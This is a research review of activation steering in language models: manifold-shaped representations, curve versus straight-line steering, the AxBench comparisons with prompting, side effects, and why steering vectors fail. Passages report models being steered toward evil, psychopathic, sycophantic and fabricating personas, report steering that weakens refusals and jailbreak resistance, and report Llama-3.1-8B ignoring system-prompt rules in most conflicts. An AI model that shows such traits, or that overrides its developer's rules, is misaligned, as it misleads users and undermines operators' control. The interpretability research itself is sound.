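In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders and looked at what each group contributed to the hidden states. In GPT-2 small, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle, in the right order. The days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B. Engels and colleagues argue that such a circle is a single two-dimensional feature, because no rotation splits it into two independent numbers or into two parts that never occur together. If so, some concepts need more than one direction to represent them.

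They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly. The researchers fitted a probe that maps a hidden state to the point

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

where d numbers the days from 0 to 6. To change the day, they moved the state to another day's point on this circle and set the rest of the state to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole hidden state from a prompt about the other day.

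So later layers get the day in the question from the circle, but the model need not do the addition on the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition to find the month six months after August. It computes 8 + 6 = 14, then converts 14 to February. The features it uses for the sum repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, which suits decimal numbers rather than a cycle of 12.

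### Fitting one curve to the states and another to the outputs

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared steering along such curves with steering straight across them. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions like "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, at layer 28 of 32. They fitted the curve in three steps:

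1. Reduce the hidden states to the 64 directions along which they vary most.
2. Average the states of all prompts that have the same correct answer, which gives seven points for the weekdays.
3. Draw a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through the points in order. For weekdays and months, the curve closes into a loop.

They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. They averaged the probability of each of the seven days over prompts with the same correct answer, and added an eighth entry for all other tokens combined. They took the square root of each entry. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the square roots form a vector of length 1, so each averaged distribution becomes a point on a sphere. The weekday outputs also form a loop, because when the answer is Monday, most of the leftover probability goes to Sunday and Tuesday.

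The output curve gives a measure of how unnatural a steered output is. At each of 50 points along a steering path, the researchers found the distribution q on the output curve closest to the model's output p, as measured by

d(p, q) = −log Σ √(p(y) q(y))

This distance is zero when p and q are identical. The score for a path is the sum over its 50 points.

### From Monday to Thursday

A small example shows what can go wrong on a straight line. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and each day's logit is ten times the dot product of the state with that day's point. All other words together contribute a fixed e³, or about 20, to the softmax denominator. The straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre.

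| State | Monday and Thursday | Tuesday and Wednesday | Other days | All other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 95.5% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| Halfway along the circle | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Halfway along the straight line | 8.5% | 38.2% | 1.6% | 51.7% |

Near the centre, every day's logit shrinks towards zero, so words that aren't days become more likely than the days. No question about weekdays would put the state there.

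Llama behaved similarly. Steering along the curve moved probability from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and then Thursday. Steering in a straight line tended to make probability jump between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes made a word unrelated to the task more likely than any word of the right kind. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a post by Goodfire, the company behind the study, shows the same contrast when steering from Monday to Friday.

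The flat circle doesn't explain the jump, because Tuesday and Wednesday would still be the closest days to the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday. But seven averages can spread over as many as six dimensions. If they were all equally far apart, Monday and Thursday would be closest to the midpoint, and Tuesday and Wednesday wouldn't be closest anywhere on the line. The real arrangement is probably somewhere between these extremes.

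The answers in the other tasks were months, letters of the alphabet, and ages from 10 to 100. In the table, lower scores mean more natural outputs.

| Task | Score along the curve | Score along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the straight line scored about 2.8 times as high as the curve. For weekdays, its score was still only about 0.02 per point, a typical overlap of 98% with a natural output. Most of the line is therefore harmless, and the damage must be concentrated in a few places or a few pairs of days. For ages, the typical overlap was about 76% on the straight line and 90% on the curve.

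The comparison also changes both the shape of the path and how much of the hidden state is replaced. Curve steering replaced only the 64 fitted components and kept the rest of the prompt's own state, while straight-line steering replaced the entire state with a mixture of two averages. Some of the difference in scores may come from how much was replaced rather than from the shape of the path.

Wurgaft and colleagues measured the distance between pairs of points along the curve of hidden states and compared it with the distance along the curve of outputs. The correlation was 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months, and 0.999 for both letters and ages. When they used straight-line distances between the hidden states instead, it fell to 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages. Gu and colleagues had found almost no link between geodesic distance and output change for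 arbitrary pairs of hidden states, so the link may hold only within a single concept.

The researchers also worked backwards from the outputs, using an optimiser to adjust a straight path of hidden states until the model's outputs followed the output curve. The path bent towards the state curve, although the optimiser's goal did not include that curve. For weekdays, months and letters, the optimised path fit the curve-following path with an R² of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for a straight line. The fit was weaker for ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24.

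The researchers extended the method to two dimensions with a synthetic task. They assigned unrelated words to the 25 squares of a grid and gave the model a random walk of 2,048 words, in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. The model's hidden states came to reflect the grid's layout, and the researchers fitted a curved sheet to them. Steering along one coordinate of the sheet moved the predictions up or down the grid with little change in horizontal position. Straight-line steering again made the predictions jump between squares.

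### Whether anything lies between the days

The model may not use the points that a spline adds between Tuesday and Wednesday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue that the weekdays are seven separate states rather than a continuous circle. When they steered the same model around the circle at layer 2, at the weekday's own token, the output barely changed near each day and then changed quickly on the way to the next. At layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues had steered, the output changed smoothly. Little processing remains after such a late layer, so a smooth path there leads almost directly to a smooth change in the logits.

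They also used the Jacobian to measure how strongly the hidden state at layer 28 responds to a small push around the circle at layer 2. The response was 3.7 times as large at points between days as at the days themselves. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral-7B and 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. In earlier studies, naturally occurring states tended to lie where small pushes have little effect, so the larger response suggests that the points between days are unnatural. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how reliably this measure identifies unnatural states.

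Positions between neighbouring days on the circle do not seem to represent the time of day. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves the state slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moves it towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift, but for clock times it was at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. When they steered prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the state halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a direction that separates "late" from "early", with its component along the circle removed, changed it by one to two hours.

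With sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the state moved towards the centre as the two days became equally likely, but it stayed on the line from the centre to one of them, so uncertainty didn't produce states in the gaps between days either. These lines are the spokes of the title. Wurgaft and colleagues had found a compatible pattern in Llama-3.1-70B, where sums with larger numbers made the model less certain and formed separate circles.

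It is hard to argue that weekdays lie on a continuous curve, since there are only seven of them. Given the evidence from Gupta and colleagues, a point between Tuesday and Wednesday probably doesn't represent Tuesday night, but steering along the curve could still produce the day names in order.

### The mean and spread of a list of numbers

A quantity that varies continuously is a fairer test. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as "533,460,689,432". The model has a single token for each number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities form a histogram, which they compared directly with the true distribution. The two matched well after about 100 numbers.

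When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the average hidden states traced a curve. Varying the standard deviation from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500 gave a second curve, roughly at right angles to the first. The usual way to steer the mean from 300 to 500 is to move halfway along the straight line from the average state for 300 to the average state for 700. This centred the output near 500 but made its spread much too large. Following a spline through the average states for the intermediate means kept the spread close to 100.

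In theory, a straight line could have worked at the end of the network. For exact normal curves with means of 300 and 700 and a standard deviation of 100, averaging the two λ's, as in the Paris and Berlin example, gives a normal curve with a mean of 500 and the same standard deviation. But real outputs don't match the normal curve exactly far from the mean, and the final normalisation places every λ on a curved surface that no straight path can follow. Either could contribute to the widening.

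Classifiers could easily tell the nine means apart at every layer, with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. But shifting the mean by adding the difference between two of the classifiers' probe vectors also widened the spread. Following a smooth path through the probes for successive means worked better, at least for means between 300 and 500. The mean and spread also appear to interact, since adding their two curves together did not correctly predict the states for other combinations of mean and spread. Controlling both therefore requires fitting a surface.

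In May 2026, an independent researcher repeated the study on the same model and found the same curves. Straight-line steering again widened the spread, while steering along the spline mostly preserved it. However, even with the original code, the probe for an in-between mean was harder to predict from its neighbours than Sarfati and colleagues had reported. The main finding on steering held up, but it has been retested only on this one numerical task.

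### What the curvature is for

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains why Claude 3.5 Haiku represents a simple quantity, the number of characters in a line, as a curve. When a text has lines of fixed width, the model has to predict where each line ends, so it has to track how many characters the current line already contains. The researchers averaged the hidden states at layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance.

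The model represents the counts along a curve that winds through six dimensions, which keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable while all the vectors stay about the same length. A straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 counts far enough apart to tell 41 from 42, and normalisation would squeeze the far end together. Giving each count its own dimension would use up 150 dimensions. A linear probe could predict the count with an R² of 0.985, but that doesn't show that the counts lie on a straight line.

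The curve also lets the model compare two numbers. Each attention layer has several parts called heads, which compare positions by taking dot products. If the model stored the count c and the line width k as plain numbers, a dot product could only multiply them, and c × k doesn't show whether the line is nearly full. Now suppose it stores each as an angle on a circle, and a head rotates the count forward by five steps. The dot product becomes

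cos(θ(k − c − 5))

where θ is the angle per character. Within one turn of the circle, this is largest when exactly five characters remain, whatever the width. Claude's curves are more complicated than circles, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate one curve to line up with the other in this way. Several heads use different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of the space left.

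Interventions confirmed that the model uses the curve. Deleting the six-dimensional subspace made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. In a line with 42 characters, the researchers replaced the average state for 42 with the average for another count, within those six dimensions, and this changed whether the model broke the line. They made the replacement at three neighbouring early layers and the last two tokens, adjusting the count at the earlier token to match. This steers the model by moving its state to another point on the curve, in a task that models learn from ordinary text.

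### When a straight line is enough

Straight-line steering often works well, and Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give a formula for how well. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements typical of a persona, such as a psychopathic one. They varied both the number N of example answers in the prompt and the strength m of a difference-of-means vector. The log-odds of an answer that fits the persona followed

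log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where a, b, γ and α are constants fitted for each persona. Each extra unit of steering adds the same amount, however many examples the prompt contains. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour.

The rule held only for steering strengths between −3 and 3 for psychopathy and two similar traits, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for personas that express moral nihilism. Stronger steering had less predictable effects, and in phi-4-mini-instruct steering had no clear effect. The experiments also treated each persona as either present or absent. Two points always lie on a line, so the experiments could not have revealed a curve through intermediate values. Missing such a curve hardly matters when someone only wants to turn a trait up or down, and a difference of means is much simpler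 to compute.

*MAxBench* (2026) compared ten methods on six concepts with more than two values. Curve steering matched the best methods on the concepts where researchers could apply it, but no method consistently beat asking for the concept in the prompt.

### What someone must know to fit a curve

To fit a curve, a researcher needs labelled examples of each of the concept's possible values. The researcher also has to choose a layer and a token position, decide whether the values form an open line, a loop or a surface, and put them in order. Wurgaft and colleagues used the real-world order of letters and ages and the known layout of the grid. For weekdays and months, they could get the order from the angle of each value's average in the plane of the two main directions of variation, but they already knew they were looking for a loop. Dual steering needs none of this, but it works only at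 the output.

Many concepts have no such order. Sarfati and colleagues give the example of cats, dogs, horses and raccoons, where nothing lies halfway between any two. Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal, sycophancy and persuasion as untested. Sycophancy probably comes in degrees, but there is no agreed scale for it, and it may have several kinds that don't fit on one line. It also shows up over a whole answer, so the output curve can't be built from a short list of tokens, as it can for the seven days.

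## How steering methods are tested and how reliable they are

Most of the experiments so far measure steering by the probability of a word or the odds between two words. But a more truthful or less sycophantic chatbot has to give whole answers that show the trait, address the question and still read normally. In *AxBench*, the best-known benchmark for this, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that asking a model for a concept in the prompt worked better than any steering method they tested.

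### Five hundred concepts and three scores

AxBench takes its concepts from sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2. Each direction in these autoencoders has a short description of the text that seems to activate it, and Wu and colleagues randomly sampled 500 descriptions per model and layer. Each concept has 72 training examples, in which GPT-4o-mini answers an instruction in a way that expresses the concept.

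In the test, the steered model responds to ordinary instructions that have nothing to do with the concept. GPT-4o-mini then gives each response 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept (C), for addressing the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or 0 if any of the three is 0. Suppose the concept is baseball and the instruction asks for a soup recipe. A good recipe that never mentions baseball gets 0, and so does an endless repetition of "baseball". A plain average would give the recipe 1.33. A fluent answer that works in baseball but only loosely addresses the request gets 2, 1 and 2 points, for a score of 1.5.

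For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini writes a short text for each concept, telling the model to include that concept, and this text goes before the instruction. The table gives average scores at layer 20 for two sizes of Gemma-2.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns a steering vector by training | 0.509 | 0.630 |
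| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder direction | 0.151 | 0.191 |

The difference of means was among the best methods at detecting concepts in text, which the benchmark tested separately, but it was close to the bottom at steering. The autoencoder's last place at steering is also surprising, because the concepts are descriptions of its own directions.

### What later work changed

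The autoencoder may have scored low because the descriptions of its directions were wrong. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled directions in Gemma-2-9B using tags from posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. For example, they labelled a direction "baseball" if it was active mainly in posts with that tag. When they steered with the best-matching directions, the scores came close to the LoRA score in AxBench. Prompting also improved with these simpler labels and still scored higher than steering. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with autoencoder directions as "controlled damage" to the model, more useful for checking what a direction means than for use in a product.

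They also found several cases where the judge, GPT-4o-mini, mistakenly gave a concept score of 0 to text that was clearly about the right topic or a closely related one. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises the concepts themselves as often very fine-grained and not organised by subject.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, were able to beat prompting on AxBench by imitating it. They first measured what a prompt does inside the model. They ran the same answer through the model with and without the steering prompt and subtracted the hidden states. The difference was large at some tokens and almost zero at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their method therefore sets the strength separately for each token:

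h′ = h + α max(0, w·h + b) z

z is the steering direction, α is the overall strength, and w and b form a small detector that sets how strongly to push at this token. Training adjusts z, w and b until the steered hidden states resemble those the prompt would produce.

With a separate z, w and b in every layer, this method (A-PSR) scored 0.871 on the 2B model and 1.120 on the 9B model. HyperSteer, which uses a second network to generate a vector from the concept's description, had already passed prompting by a small margin, with 0.742 and 1.091. Prompting therefore no longer beats every steering method on AxBench's score. A-PSR's gain came from expressing the concept more strongly, but on the 2B model its answers were noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

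The prompting score seems stable. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports 1.079 for a new implementation on the 9B model. But scores from different test set-ups aren't comparable. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA on the 2B model, far above the 0.641 in AxBench, but it trained its own LoRA, used different instructions and judged answers of 64 tokens instead of AxBench's 128.

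### Winning on logits and losing on text

Many steering studies measure how far the logit of the desired answer rises relative to the logit of its opposite, without examining any generated text. This takes one run of the model and no judge, but it can mislead. In the three-word model, for example, the final state after "He is my" is (−1, 1), and the goal is to get "mother" instead of "father".

| Vector added | Logits of father, mother, friend | "Mother" minus "father" | Most likely word |
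|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2, 0, −3 | −2 | father (88%) |
| (4, 0) | −2, 4, 5 | 6 | friend (73%) |
| (2, 2) | 2, 4, −1 | 2 | mother (88%) |

The first vector raises the logit difference by 8 and the second raises it by 4, so the first is twice as effective by this measure. But the model would then usually write "He is my friend".

Longer texts make this worse. If the same vector acts at every token, it adds 8 to the logit of "friend" at every step, whatever the previous words were. The model could easily write "He is my friend friend friend". Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in Llama-3.1-8B in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. They steered the model to obey one instruction over another and used a program to check which one each answer followed. With one vector, compliance appeared to rise to 27.6%, but 98.3% of the answers were repetition loops. They now count only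 intact answers, but a vector that ruins most answers could still get a high score on the few that remain intact.

Adding any large vector might change the output, so a test also needs a control, usually a random vector of the same length. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) used this control when steering Qwen 3.5-2B between English and Chinese at layer 18. The vector for Chinese raised the share of Chinese characters to 99.4%, while the random vector raised it only to 2.7%. Steering towards English left 0.1% Chinese characters, while the random vector left 86.6%, close to the 89.0% without steering.

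A steering vector must outperform a random vector, but this is a fairly easy test, since even scrambling random directions often left the text unchanged for many tokens in Guda's experiments. A harder control is a difference-of-means vector computed after shuffling the labels of the training examples. This vector lies along directions in which real hidden states vary, but it doesn't represent the concept. It also tends to be short, so a fair comparison requires scaling it up.

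A steering vector should be tested on prompts that were not used to compute it or to choose its strength. Srivastav computed the language directions from United Nations documents and tested them on a separate collection of sentences. AxBench chooses the strength on half of its test instructions and reports the score on the other half.

### Side effects outside the answer

AxBench detects when a steered answer is irrelevant or garbled, but not when steering has made the model worse at mathematics or easier to talk into harmful behaviour. Park and colleagues' three measures of off-target change don't detect these problems either, because they cover only a single prediction. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore ran a much wider set of tests on 23 methods and a shuffled-label control. They used AxBench's concepts on Gemma-2 and measured fluency, relevance,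 language understanding, general knowledge, mathematics, refusals, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), social bias and truthfulness.

Their combined measure of side effects is an average of eleven of these changes, each scaled by the range of its test. A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, out of a possible 2, with combined side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Some steering methods beat prompting on AxBench's score, but none expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects.

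Steering still has some advantages over prompting. Its strength is adjustable, and it can push a concept further than the prompts did. The combined measure gives every side effect equal weight, but some steering methods did better than prompting on particular abilities. For the same effect on the concept, methods that learn their vectors by training generally caused fewer side effects than methods that compute them directly, such as the difference of means.

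As a side effect, weak steering sometimes raised a score unrelated to the concept, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the gain. Yang and colleagues think this suggests that the vector also contains parts of other concepts, because general damage to the model would not depend on the vector's sign.

They then applied the vectors they had trained on English to prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows four of the methods on the 2B model. Each column gives the change from the unsteered model in the same language, on AxBench's scale of 0 to 2.

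| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

The effects on the concepts carried over almost completely to other languages, but so did the damage, which more than doubled for two of these methods. Similarly, the difference of means reduced fluency by 0.26 points in English and 0.58 in the other languages. Testing only English prompts would have missed this greater damage. FLAS, which trains a network to move hidden states along a path, also lost more than half of its effect on the concept in other languages.

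Steering methods also differ in how much training data they need. The difference of means and HyperSteer kept a relatively large part of their effect with only a few examples, while A-PSR, LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed many more. This partly makes up for the weak results of the difference of means, which is still a reasonable method to try first when examples are scarce.

### Why some behaviours respond and others don't

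Average scores hide large differences between behaviours and between individual prompts. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun tested difference-of-means steering on 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Each behaviour has a set of questions with two possible answers. For example, one question tests for a preference for immediate rewards by offering 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Braun computed each vector by comparing the hidden states after the two answers to 250 questions, then tested it on 500 other questions.

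On average, steering made the desired answers more likely, but it made them less likely for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on the behaviour.

Braun found two properties of the training pairs that predict how well a behaviour will respond. Let dᵢ be the difference between the two hidden states for question i, and let v be the average of all these differences, which is the steering vector. The first property is agreement, the average cosine similarity between each dᵢ and v. The second is how well the two groups of hidden states separate along v:

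d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

Here m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the two groups along v, and s₊² and s₋² are their variances. Behaviours with high agreement or a high d′ had larger effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

Low agreement is a problem of angle, not length. Relative to their average, the lengths of the differences vary about as much for behaviours that respond well as for those that respond badly. But the typical dᵢ is about twice as long as v for the most responsive behaviours and more than four times as long for the least responsive ones, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel out. If all the dᵢ had the same length L, then

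‖v‖² = mean(dᵢ·v) = L‖v‖ × agreement

so the length of v would be L times the agreement. A ratio of 2 therefore corresponds to an agreement of 0.5, or a typical angle of 60°, and a ratio of 4 to about 76°. Even for the most responsive behaviours, a typical pair points well away from the vector that is supposed to represent it.

This also complicates the results because Braun adds v at its natural length. Behaviours with high agreement have longer vectors, so they get a bigger push, which probably explains part of their larger effect. The share of questions that move the wrong way is better evidence, since lengthening a small push shouldn't change whether it helps or hurts.

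Better training prompts didn't make steering more reliable. Braun tried seven formats, some of which added five worked examples or an instruction to show the behaviour. Cosine similarities between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, so some were almost unrelated, but they worked about equally well and tended to fail on the same behaviours. Adding instructions considerably raised the agreement between pairs without improving reliability. One likely reason is that the same instruction adds much the same difference to every pair. High agreement can therefore help predict which behaviours will respond to steering, but raising it artificially doesn't improve the response. All the tests used the original question format, which may have put vectors from other formats at a disadvantage.

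Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to 38 datasets and six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. Their best predictor was the signal-to-noise ratio

SNR = ‖v‖² / (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋)

which is half the square of the separation score that Henry used to divide networks into segments. Across all models, datasets and layers, it had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, the rate at which the logit difference grows as the steering gets stronger. The correlation was still 0.74 after controlling for the dataset or for the layer. Agreement did almost as well. Two more elaborate measures of the shape of the point clouds did worse, so a simple calculation on the training data already gives a useful warning that a vector may not work.

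To find out why the ratio predicts success, they built artificial hidden states from one known concept direction and many other features. The ratio was closely related to how well the difference of means recovered the known direction (rank correlation 0.91), but only weakly related to the number of other active features (−0.33). This suggests that steering fails when the estimated direction is poor. Braun instead explains that some behaviours have no single direction, so no fixed vector can represent them well.

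The artificial data always contain a true direction, so they can't be used to decide between the two views. Braun's data give some support to the second. For most behaviours, vectors from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs, so collecting more pairs of the same kind would barely change the vector. But if another feature always accompanies the behaviour in the training questions, more pairs wouldn't remove it from the vector. Both studies measure only the logits of fixed answers, so steering that works well by this measure could still produce poor text.

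### Readable but hard to steer

Good separation along the difference of means is a promising sign, but the direction with the best separation isn't necessarily the best one for steering. Balp-Straffon and colleagues studied conflicts between a system prompt, in which a developer sets the rules, and a user's request. For example, the system prompt might ask for plain text and the user for JSON, a format for structured data. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only about 10% of such conflicts. A linear probe on the hidden state could nonetheless predict with 97% accuracy, before the answer began, which instruction the model would follow. Predictions based only on the type of conflict and the wording of the instructions were 80% accurate.

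They then tried to make the model follow the system prompt, using four of the conflicts and 768 answers per setting. The best-separating direction was Σ⁻¹ times the difference of means, which is the ideal probe for Gaussian clusters. The alternative directions came from a separate logistic probe for each conflict.

| Direction added at layer 12 | Intact answers that followed the system prompt |
|---|---|
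| none | 13.2% |
| best-separating direction | 15.6% |
| any one of the four probes, strength 5 | 11% to 26% |
| average of the four probes, strength 5 | 39.5% |
| average of the four probes, strength 7 | 53.0% |

The best-separating direction had almost no effect on compliance and caused refusals and repetition. The distinction between probes and steering vectors partly predicts this, but it can't explain everything, because the most successful direction was an average of probes. Averaging may have removed what was specific to each conflict. The researchers didn't steer with the plain difference of means, which would have been the natural comparison.

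The results behind the 53% are also uneven. In the conflicts over JSON and over past versus present tense, steering worked well when the system prompt asked for one option and hardly at all when it asked for the other. A vector that simply favoured one option, whoever had asked for it, would produce the same pattern, so it is unclear whether the vector made the model more obedient to the system prompt in these two conflicts.

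A direction chosen because it separates two classes well can still steer well, as Srivastav's results on language show. Srivastav first found the 150 directions along which the hidden states varied most, then chose the one that best separated the two languages. The Σ⁻¹ formula isn't restricted to high-variance directions and favours those with little variance, which may be why it produced such a poor steering vector. Language may also be an easier concept to control. Srivastav checked whether the steered answers kept their meaning, using a judge that wasn't told which answers had been steered. They often did at suitable layers and strengths, but strong steering in late layers led to repetition.

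### More layers and fewer tokens

A behaviour that barely responds to one vector at one layer may respond to a better intervention. Heyman and Vandeputte tested this on three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. To compare methods fairly, they adjusted each method's strength until the model's answers were as coherent as those from prompting. They then rated how strongly the answers showed the trait, from 0 to 100.

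| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Learned vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Learned vector, one layer, strength set per token | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Learned vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Learned vectors, all layers, strength set per token | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

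Someone who tried only the difference of means might have concluded that these traits were hard to steer. Setting the strength separately for each token helped considerably when steering at a single layer, but steering at all layers helped more. With all layers steered, varying the strength by token made little difference, perhaps because later layers can move the effect to the tokens that need it.

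These vectors are trained on answers the same model gave when prompted to show the trait, so the method needs a prompt that works. It also did less well on instructions about format. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of them with prompting and 71.9% with the best steering method. Some of these instructions include a detail, such as the number of sections, that a single vector for "use sections" can't specify.

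Steering and prompting also work together. When Heyman and Vandeputte combined their single-layer steering method with prompting, Gemma-2-9B followed 93.1% of the format instructions, with almost no loss of coherence. Mistral-7B improved from 61.8% to 85.5%, but its coherence score fell from 81.5 to 75.5.
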